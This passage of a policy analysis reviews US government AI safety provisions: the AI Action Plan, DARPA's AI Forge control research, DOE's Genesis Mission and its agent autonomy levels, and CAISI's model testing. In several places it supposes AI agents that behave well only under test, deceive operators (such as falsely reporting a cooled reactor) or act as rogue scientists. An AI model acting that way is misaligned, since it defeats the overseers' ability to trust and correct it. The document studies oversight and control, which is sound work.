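Under the plan, CAISI should lead the tests in partnership with the developers, with help from agencies that know about weapons and cyber risks. It should also examine adversaries' AI systems for foreign influence and backdoors (hidden flaws that let an outsider in or change a model's behavior). DOE, the Pentagon and other agencies should recruit leading AI researchers so that the government can keep testing AI systems well. The recommendation specifies who should act and, loosely, which systems they should test. It doesn't specify what would trigger a test, such as a planned release, and it sets no consequence for a bad result or penalty for a company that declines to take part.

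The White House said that agencies that use AI should evaluate their own systems using guidelines from NIST and CAISI. It added that regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. That remark gave regulators nothing to enforce in 2025, though later administrations could build on it.

The AI Action Plan says NIST and CAISI should work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams have standards, practices and equipment for AI failures. It says the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency should add AI to its incident response playbooks and require agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI and privacy officials and CAISI, as appropriate. It also says the Pentagon, Homeland Security and ODNI should encourage people to share information about AI vulnerabilities responsibly.

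An AI agent that damaged a power company's network would fit this description of an incident, but it would be harder to fit into a cybersecurity playbook. After a break-in, a response team typically isolates the affected machines, finds out how the intruder got in and restores a clean copy of the software. If the AI system itself caused the harm, a clean copy of the model will probably have the same fault. Christopher Covino of IAPS called the incident items "a strong start" but wanted a standing group to coordinate the federal response when an AI incident affects several parts of the economy at once.

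### Loss of control and outside review in the text

The Action Plan does not use the phrase "loss of control", and none of its recommendations describes an AI system that its operators cannot correct or stop. It uses the word "alignment", but never for the research field of that name. In one place the word refers to whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. The earlier FASST bill did list deception of operators and action against human intentions among the risks to classify.

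Some passages of the AI Action Plan came close to addressing loss of control. In the introduction, the White House promised to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" but did not assign the job to anyone. The plan called for AI systems in safety-critical and homeland security uses to be able to detect shifts in their own performance and signs of malicious activity. It also called for CAISI to look for "malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. The control research came closest, but its relevance to loss of control depended on how DARPA would interpret a single sentence.

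The plan also provides no outside reviewer for AI that the Pentagon or DOE builds or uses. CAISI is outside both departments but still within the executive branch, and the White House gave it no authority to inspect a military system or a laboratory's model. CAISI is an outside tester for a company's model, as long as the company cooperates. The plan includes university researchers and industry experts as hackathon participants and partners in writing standards, but neither role gives them a right to see a system or object to its use.

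### AI Forge, the DARPA-led program

DARPA and NSF, working with CAISI, turned the research recommendation into a program called AI Forge. Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies met at a workshop in January 2026 to agree on research problems. In June the agencies released the resulting agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which has fifteen challenges for university teams, five each on interpretability, control and robustness.

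The agenda addresses loss of control much more directly than the Action Plan does. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and describes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward something other than what they wanted (goal misspecification), or a model may learn a behavior that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation (goal misgeneralization). DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their own competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high.

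Another challenge concerns sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an AI agent can do. Researchers should assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operators'. DARPA gives the example of an AI scientist that exhibits "rogue behavior", and the sandbox must prevent it from doing physical or digital harm. This worry is reasonable, since the government is also investing in automated laboratories. Operators would also need ways to intervene while the agent is running, such as pausing it or taking away one of its tools.

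DARPA notes that an agent may behave well because it is in a test, which the White House had not mentioned. The agency asks for tests that change conditions suddenly, probe for deception and drifting goals, and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. For failures that develop over many steps, it wants methods that trace the cause without access to the model's internals. Such methods would especially help the Pentagon, which often buys models whose makers keep the internals secret.

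Military agents need to act quickly, which limits how far the control research can go. If a person had to approve every action, the agent would often be too slow to be useful, so DARPA suggests requiring approval in advance only for high-stakes actions and checking others afterward or by sampling. It wants containment "without degrading mission effectiveness". Before the research begins, DARPA already "takes the position" that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, even though an enemy could corrupt such systems by feeding them false data.

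The AI Forge awards are small by the standards of frontier AI. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. Six awards of $3 million would total $18 million. *About AI Forge*, on the program website run by the company GovSignals, lists a cap of $1.5 million per project in the first cycle, excluding computing. A university may submit one proposal per cycle. A Governing Council picks the winners and later watches them demonstrate their results. Teams should release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so other developers could use their methods without paying.

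DOE's national laboratories and their NNSA weapons experts cannot take part in the main AI control research program that came out of the plan, even as partners of a university. But the frontier companies helped choose its research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's web page, invites them to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. The companies' knowledge is hard to replace, but they also have an interest in which tests their products will face.

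DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a later version of the site, lists nine challenges for a second cycle. One is to control AI systems that do research and run experiments autonomously. Another, under a new heading of AI assurance, is to keep checking whether a system can still be trusted for a mission as conditions change. More than a year after the White House recommended the program, it had produced a good list of problems and a way to fund work on them, but no agency has to use the resulting solutions.

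### What agencies had carried out by August 2026

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, audits all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of August 27. The center counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the status of the other 33 from public information. "Completed" is a modest standard, meaning that an agency had produced a public administrative output such as a document or a program. The auditors noted that the record was strongest where issuing such an output was enough.

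The laboratory items did fairly well. NSF announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, four times the size of its initial program, and funded testbeds in agriculture, transportation, disaster response and other fields. NNSA launched its first enterprise cloud for secret nuclear weapons data, but published no figures on how much anyone uses it. The safety and security items had less to show:

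| Item | Lead | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness program | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | AI Forge running; no active projects in late August, according to GovSignals |
| Testing hackathon | Pentagon, DOE, CAISI and others | No status in the Wilson Center review |
| AI incident response | NIST, Homeland Security and others | No status in the review |
| Virtual proving ground | Pentagon | No status in the review; NSPM-11 ordered an AI test range in June 2026 |
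| Standards for high-security data centers | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, NIST and others | First NIST draft, with basic recommendations |
| Evaluations of frontier models | CAISI | Several published, all of Chinese models |
| Enforced screening of DNA orders | No lead agency | No new government-wide enforcement found |

Work may have begun even where no status is reported. Military and intelligence agencies do much of their work in secret, and the Pentagon could have scoped its proving ground without announcing it. But secrecy makes a safety provision less valuable, because outsiders cannot tell a working test program from one that never started.

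CAISI's published evaluations are among the clearest signs of activity. But the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. It attributed this partly to industry confusion about what benchmarks are good for. Another explanation is that the plan never told agencies to use the findings.

### Reactions to the plan

Groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI were mostly pleased, perhaps because they had feared worse. CAISI's survival had been uncertain until about six weeks before, and the plan mentioned it 17 times, as Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of IAPS pointed out. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) praised the sections on frontier model evaluations, interpretability and control, and incident response. He liked that incident planning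 makes the country more resilient "without directly burdening innovation", but he cautioned that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed.

Other commentators objected to the plan's light touch. Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*, reported that critics considered the plan a big favor to large technology companies. Oscar Delaney of IAPS thought it required too little transparency from American developers. He was concerned about the models that companies use internally before release, which may be more advanced than anything an adversary has. A voluntary program can test such a model only if the company offers it, and Delaney suggested legal protection for whistleblowers as a simple remedy. Bullock's point about burdens doesn't address this problem, because a developer with something worrying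 to hide has the strongest reason not to volunteer.

Jam Kraprayoon, also of IAPS, supported the proving ground but wanted it to do more. He wrote that the Pentagon did not yet have testbeds or guidance made specifically for frontier systems, although it had just signed contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. He proposed formal channels for third-party experts to supplement the vendors' own evaluations. These channels would have provided some of the outside review that the plan lacks.

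Oliver Guest and O'Brien raised the objection that bears most directly on loss of control. They accepted that the United States has good security reasons to want to lead, but argued that the focus on beating China "downplays" the danger to both countries from powerful AI systems that no human controls. The two governments might need to agree on common limits, such as keeping AI models reasoning in ordinary human language so that people can read the steps and notice when something is wrong. A race makes such an agreement harder because each side would suspect the other of dropping the limit to gain speed.

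Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the first three executive orders accompanying the plan all promoted or accelerated AI development, and asked whether the security items would get orders too. Without such orders, agencies with shrinking staffs and budgets would have to choose what to neglect. The administration's main orders on frontier model testing and military AI came in June 2026, almost eleven months after the plan. In August 2026, lawmakers were still calling its AI strategy "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). A large order for the national laboratories had come much sooner, in November 2025, to speed up science.

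## What is the Genesis Mission, and does it build frontier AI?

The Genesis Mission is DOE's program to speed up science with AI. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). DOE mostly does not build frontier AI under the program. The national laboratories train specialized scientific models and get general-purpose models from American companies. The closest to an exception is Genesis-Science-1, an open model with about a trillion parameters that the company Arcee AI is training with DOE's help. The order doesn't require anyone to test these systems for danger, though DOE and its laboratories have begun some safety work.

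### Who leads the Mission and what DOE must build

Trump assigned Energy Secretary Chris Wright to set the Mission's priorities and carry it out within the Department of Energy. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Wright chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, to direct the program, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

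DOE's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system for doing research with AI. Trump listed six things that it must provide, as far as practicable:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing that can train and run large models;
- AI agents and other frameworks that explore designs, evaluate experimental results and automate work;
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
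- foundation models for particular scientific fields;
- secure access to federal, proprietary, open and synthetic data;
- equipment for autonomous or AI-assisted experiments and manufacturing.

Gil wants these parts to work as a closed loop. Suppose a chemist needs a better battery material. One agent would search past results and propose candidates, and another would set up supercomputer simulations to narrow them down. A third would send the best few to a robotic laboratory, and the measurements would go back to the first agent. Argonne National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a set of slides on the Mission, includes a diagram with agents for all of these jobs. The loop could save a lot of time because nobody has to carry each result to the next step, but it also lets software decide what a machine does next with real chemicals.

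In his Genesis Mission order, Trump asked only for "domain-specific" foundation models. The order does not mention general-purpose frontier models or AGI, although its opening section describes a race for dominance in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

The deadlines run from the day he signed:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | The energy secretary sends Kratsios at least 20 scientific challenges |
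| February 22 (90 days) | DOE identifies the computers, storage and networks it can use |
| March 24 (120 days) | DOE identifies the first data and models, and plans how to bring in outside data |
| July 22 (240 days) | DOE reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| August 21 (270 days) | DOE seeks to demonstrate a first working capability on at least one challenge |
| November 24 (one year) | The energy secretary sends the first annual report |

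The August requirement was only that DOE "seek to" demonstrate the capability if funding was available, so a good-faith attempt would have met it.

### What the protective clauses protect

The order's protective provisions cover data and access. DOE must run the Platform under the government's rules on classification, supply chain security and cybersecurity. Outside partners must meet "uniform and stringent" data-handling requirements and comply with privacy and export-control law. DOE must also set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting" of users and collaborators. The order encourages, but does not require, other agencies that contribute data to take suitable security measures.

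Like the cybersecurity duty in the FASST bill, these clauses help protect against theft but do little about a model that misbehaves while an authorized user is running it. If a vetted chemist starts an agent that runs a dangerous reaction she never asked for, nobody has broken the access rules. The order requires vetting for people and institutions but has no similar procedure for the agents they start.

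The order does not contain the word "safety", and it uses "alignment" to mean agreement with the administration's research priorities. The only testing it mentions is the testing of scientific hypotheses by AI agents. It does not direct DOE to test the models or agents themselves, before or after researchers begin using them. By contrast, a bill for FASST, the Mission's forerunner, directed DOE to classify risks such as deception.

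The July 22 review of robotic laboratories comes closest to a safety provision. DOE had to consider the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments, which could include limits on what an agent may start by itself. But DOE only had to conduct the review, and Trump set no deadline for adopting standards. Existing law on worker and nuclear safety still applies in the laboratories.

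### The annual report to the president

One section of the order has the title "Evaluation and Reporting", which might suggest tests of AI systems. What it requires is a yearly progress report. The energy secretary must describe:

1. the Platform's operational status and capabilities;
2. progress in connecting the national laboratories and other research partners;
3. how many people use the Platform, including students, and what training they get;
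4. research results, such as measurable advances, publications and prototypes;
5. the scope and results of partnerships with companies;
6. any further legal authority or help from other agencies that the Mission needs.

None of the six topics requires the energy secretary to report an accident, a failed test or an agent that ignored its instructions, though a secretary worried about AI agents could use the sixth topic to ask for new powers.

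The report goes to the president through the White House budget director and Kratsios, who is himself one of the Mission's leaders. The order does not require DOE to publish it or send it to Congress. The first report was due on November 24, 2026. No public version appears to have come out by early December, though the president may already have it.

### The challenges and the 297 projects

DOE published 26 challenges on February 12, 2026 (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). According to Argonne National Laboratory, DOE's offices submitted 134 ideas in late 2024, before Trump returned to office and while FASST was still the plan, and DOE narrowed them to 33 and then 26. DOE's call for research proposals had 21 topics, including fusion, critical minerals, water supplies, particle physics and AI-driven laboratories.

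The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought this was too many. Its paper *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* noted that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26" and advised DOE to choose a handful with results Congress could measure. A program with so many goals also tends to produce many specialized models, because a model of the power grid is little use for designing an enzyme.

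Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil said was about two and a half times the next largest response in DOE's history (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In July, DOE selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The largest project is a $60 million, three-year effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

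Most of the July awards are for small first-phase teams. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* puts these awards at $500,000 to $750,000 each, far too little to train a frontier model. In October DOE added six more first-phase awards and 12 larger projects, bringing the first-year total to 297. In one of the larger projects, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a simulated copy of its SPARC fusion device. In another, the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for engineering crops and microbes. The teams have had only a few months, so it is too early to judge progress toward the goal of doubling scientific productivity.

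### The money and the dispute over its source

On July 22, Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Mission (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). This figure is the sum of agency pledges, and Congress has not appropriated $5 billion for the Mission. DOE's awards to research teams are much smaller. DOE awarded about $250 million in July and another $159 million to 12 larger projects in October, for a total of about $409 million, compared with the $293 million it had first set aside.

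DOE had also announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, largely at the national laboratories, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). Lockwood wrote that DOE had "recolored" this money as Genesis funding. His breakdown includes $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing program that is more than twenty years old, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion facility in San Diego. The Institute for Progress also found that most Genesis funding came from DOE's regular budget. The main new money it identified came from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and the NNSA $115 million.

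All the physicists who spoke to ScienceInsider expected DOE to cut their programs' funding to help pay for Genesis. Almeida (2026) wrote in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* that nuclear physicists learned in March of cuts of roughly a third, even though Congress had kept science funding fairly steady. That figure comes from a vendor's blog, so it is weak evidence for the size of any cut. In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds.

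The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 added to the suspicion. It would cut DOE's Office of Science by $1.261 billion, according to the AAU, an association of research universities, and provide $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the Mission and build AI supercomputers. The similar amounts do not prove that the cut would fund the new office. The House had signaled that it would leave out the money for that office. Gil told Axios that for the Mission to last, Congress must spend more on research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the program. Until such a law passes, a later president could end the program by signing an order.

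### Did DOE show a working Platform in time?

DOE presented the Platform at a summit in Washington on July 22, a month before the August deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that DOE showed a recorded video after several delays and false starts. In the video, a researcher chooses a frontier model through a "Model Access Gateway", generates a key and starts work without waiting for a purchase order. The researcher can then connect the model to simulation tools and laboratory data. DOE's engineers had also built a single login for all partner institutions, which had been difficult both technically and administratively.

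Some people in the audience had hoped for a live demonstration. The director of the Savannah River laboratory told FedScoop that his staff looked forward to using the Platform "as it emerges", which suggests it was still partly under construction.

Earlier, in June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle it called "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". Scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) designed it with AI and two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, and worked with the NNSA's Kansas City plant. They dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful tests in May. NNSA said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing.

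Aires Tide flew, so it is better evidence than a video. But the team also used 3D printing and some of the world's fastest computers, and NNSA's announcement does not identify the AI models or separate AI's contribution from that of the other tools. Together, the vehicle and the video probably satisfy the order's lenient wording.

### The agreements with AI companies

According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), 24 organizations signed memorandums of understanding with the department in December 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD. Such memorandums generally state intentions and create few binding obligations. Some signers had active projects with the laboratories, while others had only responded to a request for information. The announcement's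 one condition is that products for the Mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they do not depend on one maker's hardware. It does not require models to be tested before the laboratories use them, though individual contracts might.

DOE formed the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. Members contribute computing power, access to models, expertise or other help in exchange for access to DOE's data, experts and facilities. By July, 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies had joined, and partners had committed more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026). That total consists of computing credits, model access, staff expertise and some direct funding.

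The Institute for Progress favored partnerships because companies lead in AI for science and have more computers, money and specialists. It warned DOE against simply handing data and expertise to industry. Partnerships also make safety testing harder to require, because an agency that gets its models partly as gifts is poorly placed to demand intrusive tests from the companies that provide them.

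### How the laboratories' models compare with frontier models

The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026), a set of slides from May, describes the consortium of laboratories that develops AI for the Mission. The consortium's director, Rick Stevens, had argued for FASST two years earlier. The slides list 16 early model teams, including ones for the power grid, magnetic fusion, critical minerals, combustion, biological systems and microchip design. Models this specialized do not count as frontier models, however good they are in their fields.

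Argonne, a DOE laboratory, is working with NVIDIA and Oracle to add two large computers, Equinox and Solstice. In October 2025 NVIDIA announced that Equinox would have 10,000 of its Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. DOE could train a large general-purpose model on a machine the size of Solstice if it used most of the machine for months. But scientists in many fields will be competing for time on it, and companies have invested more than $100 billion in new data centers. Because industry can spend so much more, the Institute for Progress suggested that DOE might do better as a coordinator than as a builder.

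| | Laboratory science models | Genesis-Science-1 | Commercial frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains them | National laboratories and research teams | Arcee AI, with DOE data and experts | The companies |
| Size | Varies by field | About a trillion parameters | Mostly secret; Stevens put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion |
| Range of tasks | One scientific field | Language and code, mainly for scientific computing | General |
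| Computing | DOE supercomputers and cloud | Arcee AI secures it | Company data centers |

### Genesis-Science-1

DOE and Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1, a language model, on July 22, 2026. DOE will give away the model's weights so that a laboratory can keep one version for years and run it on its own machines. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company obtains the computing power, trains the model and builds the software around it, while DOE's scientists choose the problems, supply data and judge whether the results are sound. Arcee planned to release the model before the end of 2026.

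Genesis-Science-1's size would probably have put it near the FASST bill's threshold for "frontier AI", but size alone is a weak reason to call it a frontier model. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters and uses only some of them at a time, and neither partner published test scores for the new model with the announcement. Arcee described the best closed American systems as "superb" and argued for its own model mainly on grounds of control and ownership. Even if Genesis-Science-1 turns out to be excellent, it will be a frontier model that a company trained with a contribution from DOE.

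The partners plan sensible limits on the model's use in the laboratories, where it may work as an agent for days on a supercomputer. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says that approved tools will run in sandboxes and that the system will record each prompt, tool call and code change. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication or resource use. The model will not get "blanket access to DOE systems".

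The sandbox, records and approvals apply only where a laboratory enforces them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them, and DOE acknowledges that each institution must build and enforce its own controls. DOE hopes its open models will be useful in biology, among other fields, but the published plans do not mention testing models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Applications to contribute training data go through five reviews, which cover scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for evaluation, technical integration and final selection. The rights and handling review could catch dangerous biological data, and DOE reviews laboratory materials before releasing them, but neither step would show what the finished model can do.

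DOE is also bringing in open models that companies have built independently. Reflection AI, an American company, will provide such models at the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

### Companies' frontier models, including in weapons work

The Mission uses frontier models far more than it builds them. Its agents run on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", according to the Department of Energy (DOE)'s April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team*. A company's model plans the work and calls on the laboratories' specialized models for predictions, for example about a new alloy. The agents are to develop hypotheses, run simulations, carry out experiments and manage production. The research teams that DOE selected in 2026 also get access to companies' models through the Platform.

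This includes the nuclear weapons complex. The fact sheet lists frontier reasoning models that DOE and the NNSA have "tuned", which generally means training them further on an organization's own material. DOE announced at the launch that it would use AI to help keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable. The Institute for Progress lists "deploying more and better nuclear weapons" among the aims of the 26 challenges, along with better detection of nuclear threats. These plans concern design, production and maintenance, and none gives AI a role in deciding whether to use a weapon. In June 2026, NSPM-11 gave the Mission another national security task.

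Tuning a model can change how it behaves and weaken its safeguards, even if the company checked it carefully before delivery. Only tests of the tuned version can show whether this has happened. If the tuning used classified weapons data, DOE or a tester with the right clearances has to run those tests.

### Safety work inside the Mission

DOE has set up some of the testing that Trump's order left out. According to a fact sheet from the models team, the team's "Evaluation and Assurance" work creates tools to test each model for robustness, scientific validity and safety. The consortium that Stevens directs has an AI security and safety team led by Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and an evaluation team led by Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley.

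These assignments name specific people, which is more than the FASST bill would have guaranteed, but neither the fact sheet nor the slides specify a score that would keep a model out of use. The slides also give no budget for the two teams, which share the consortium's initial $30 million with groups working on data, agents and other matters. One of those groups develops "self-improving models". If a model keeps changing itself in response to new results, a test may no longer describe it a month later, so the evaluators would have to keep repeating their work.

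None of the 21 topics in DOE's call for proposals was AI safety. The closest was cybersecurity for AI-driven science, which covers protecting model weights, records of where data came from, and the "decision chains" of autonomous laboratories. A team could study how to detect an agent that has gone wrong under that topic, although DOE's main concern there is tampering by outsiders.

DOE says openness and human judgment keep AI-driven science trustworthy. McKenzie reported that Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued in *Science* that AI must produce results others can verify, with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said the Aires Tide project kept "human judgment firmly at the center". Public scrutiny is a good defense against false results, but it works less well for classified projects and comes too late to prevent an injury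 during an experiment. Gil has also told staff to act with an urgency that "will feel deeply uncomfortable", which does not encourage them to stop and check.

### Rules for agents that run experiments

The most detailed safety guidance in the Mission comes from a working meeting on AI agents. Argonne National Laboratory includes its recommendations in the 2026 slides. The participants proposed that builders give an agent the least autonomy that will do the job, and raise it only when the agent's record supports the change. They described four levels:

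| Level | Typical work | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory analysis | Literature searches, coding help, hypotheses | Logs, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools; human review is optional |
| 2. Supervised workflow | Analyses or simulations with many steps | Review of the plan, checkpoints, approval for costly steps |
| 3. Validated, repeatable workflow | Repeated analyses and benchmark runs | Fixed versions, repeat tests after changes, signed outputs |
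| 4. Facility or safety-relevant | Instruments, scarce resources, physical systems | A fixed protocol, minimal access rights, independent telemetry and a kill switch |

Independent telemetry means measurements that do not pass through the agent. If an agent in a chemistry laboratory falsely reported that it had cooled a reactor, a separate thermometer would reveal the error or deception. A kill switch lets a person stop the agent immediately, but someone has to be watching, and some reactions will continue after the software stops. A fixed protocol helps with this by restricting the agent to steps people have approved beforehand.

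The participants also wanted a record of every serious run, including the agent's plans, tool calls and errors, and each time a person approved, corrected or vetoed something. Evaluators would judge how the agent reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right. They would check, for example, whether it had respected its permissions, made unsafe substitutions, or hidden a changed assumption after recovering from a failure. The recommended methods include red-teaming and audits of a sample of runs.

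These recommendations do better on the four questions for a safety provision than the order does. They specify what builders should do at each level of risk and call for evidence before an agent gets more autonomy. An agent without that evidence keeps its current level of autonomy. Their weakness is that they aren't binding. A laboratory director could make them a condition of using an instrument, but the order doesn't require it.

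DOE's funding rules may give applicants a reason to promise more autonomy than a cautious safety officer would like. Applicants had to demonstrate an "AI advantage", meaning something that AI can do and traditional methods cannot. Argonne National Laboratory counts autonomous experiments and AI control of laboratory equipment as examples.

Several projects will soon test this. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with the company Ginkgo Bioworks on an autonomous laboratory for microbes that live without oxygen. In October 2026 DOE announced $30 million over three years for four robotics testbeds at national laboratories (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026). MOAT-Core, one of the larger new research projects, is meant to run particle accelerators autonomously. That is Level 4 work by the working meeting's standards,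 so the AI should have a fixed protocol and a kill switch before it controls a beam.

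## Who tests frontier models for the US government, and for what?

Three groups test frontier models for the federal government. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, runs unclassified tests. NNSA and the national laboratories run classified nuclear tests. Under an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass a classified threshold for cyber skill. All three look mainly at what a malicious person could do with a model's help. Companies give them access voluntarily, and none of the testers can veto a release. The Commerce Department did force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, but it used export-control law.

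| | CAISI | NNSA and laboratories | Cyber benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives access | Developers, by agreement; anyone can download open models | Developers, by agreement | Developers, for up to 30 days |
| What it measures | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; how foreign models compare | Help with nuclear or radiological weapons | Cyber capabilities |
| Who sees the results | Developers and agencies; the public, for some Chinese models | Officials with clearances; developers see what NNSA can share | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
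| What they can change | A company's safeguards; advice to other agencies | A company's safeguards | Whether a model counts as covered, and who gets it early |

### CAISI's mandate and means

CAISI made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. The institute and its British counterpart nevertheless published the results of joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024.

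When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed under the guise of national security. The center was to become industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the name the center adopted in the fall of 2026 but describes much the same mandate. The center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Resisting foreign regulation is hard to reconcile with testing, because a damaging result about an American model would help a foreign regulator argue for regulating it.

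CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics worry that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

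CAISI is a small civilian office that cannot employ its own weapons designers and virologists, but it can borrow expertise from other agencies. In November 2024 the Commerce Department created the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), chaired by the institute. Its first members came from the Pentagon, the NSA, DOE and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The task force coordinates tests and does not change any agency's powers.

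### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed recent report is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which NIST released on May 1, 2026. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run the model on rented chips without the company's permission. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not select the ones that made the model look worst.

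To turn the results into a single ranking, CAISI used a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the difficulties and abilities from all the results and put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

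| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Moving programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models only about two months old. The gap is widest on private tests such as PortBench, which CAISI built, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That supports CAISI's estimate, since a model cannot have picked up the answers to a private test during training. The cyber score is a weakness because CAISI estimated it from a subset of its benchmark's 285 challenges, yet that one benchmark counts for a fifth of the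 overall ranking.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. The report is more useful for judging how fast China is catching up, or why American companies are adopting Chinese models, than for judging whether the model is dangerous. It includes cyber challenges, but CAISI reported no tests of weapons knowledge, the model's safeguards or how it behaves without supervision.

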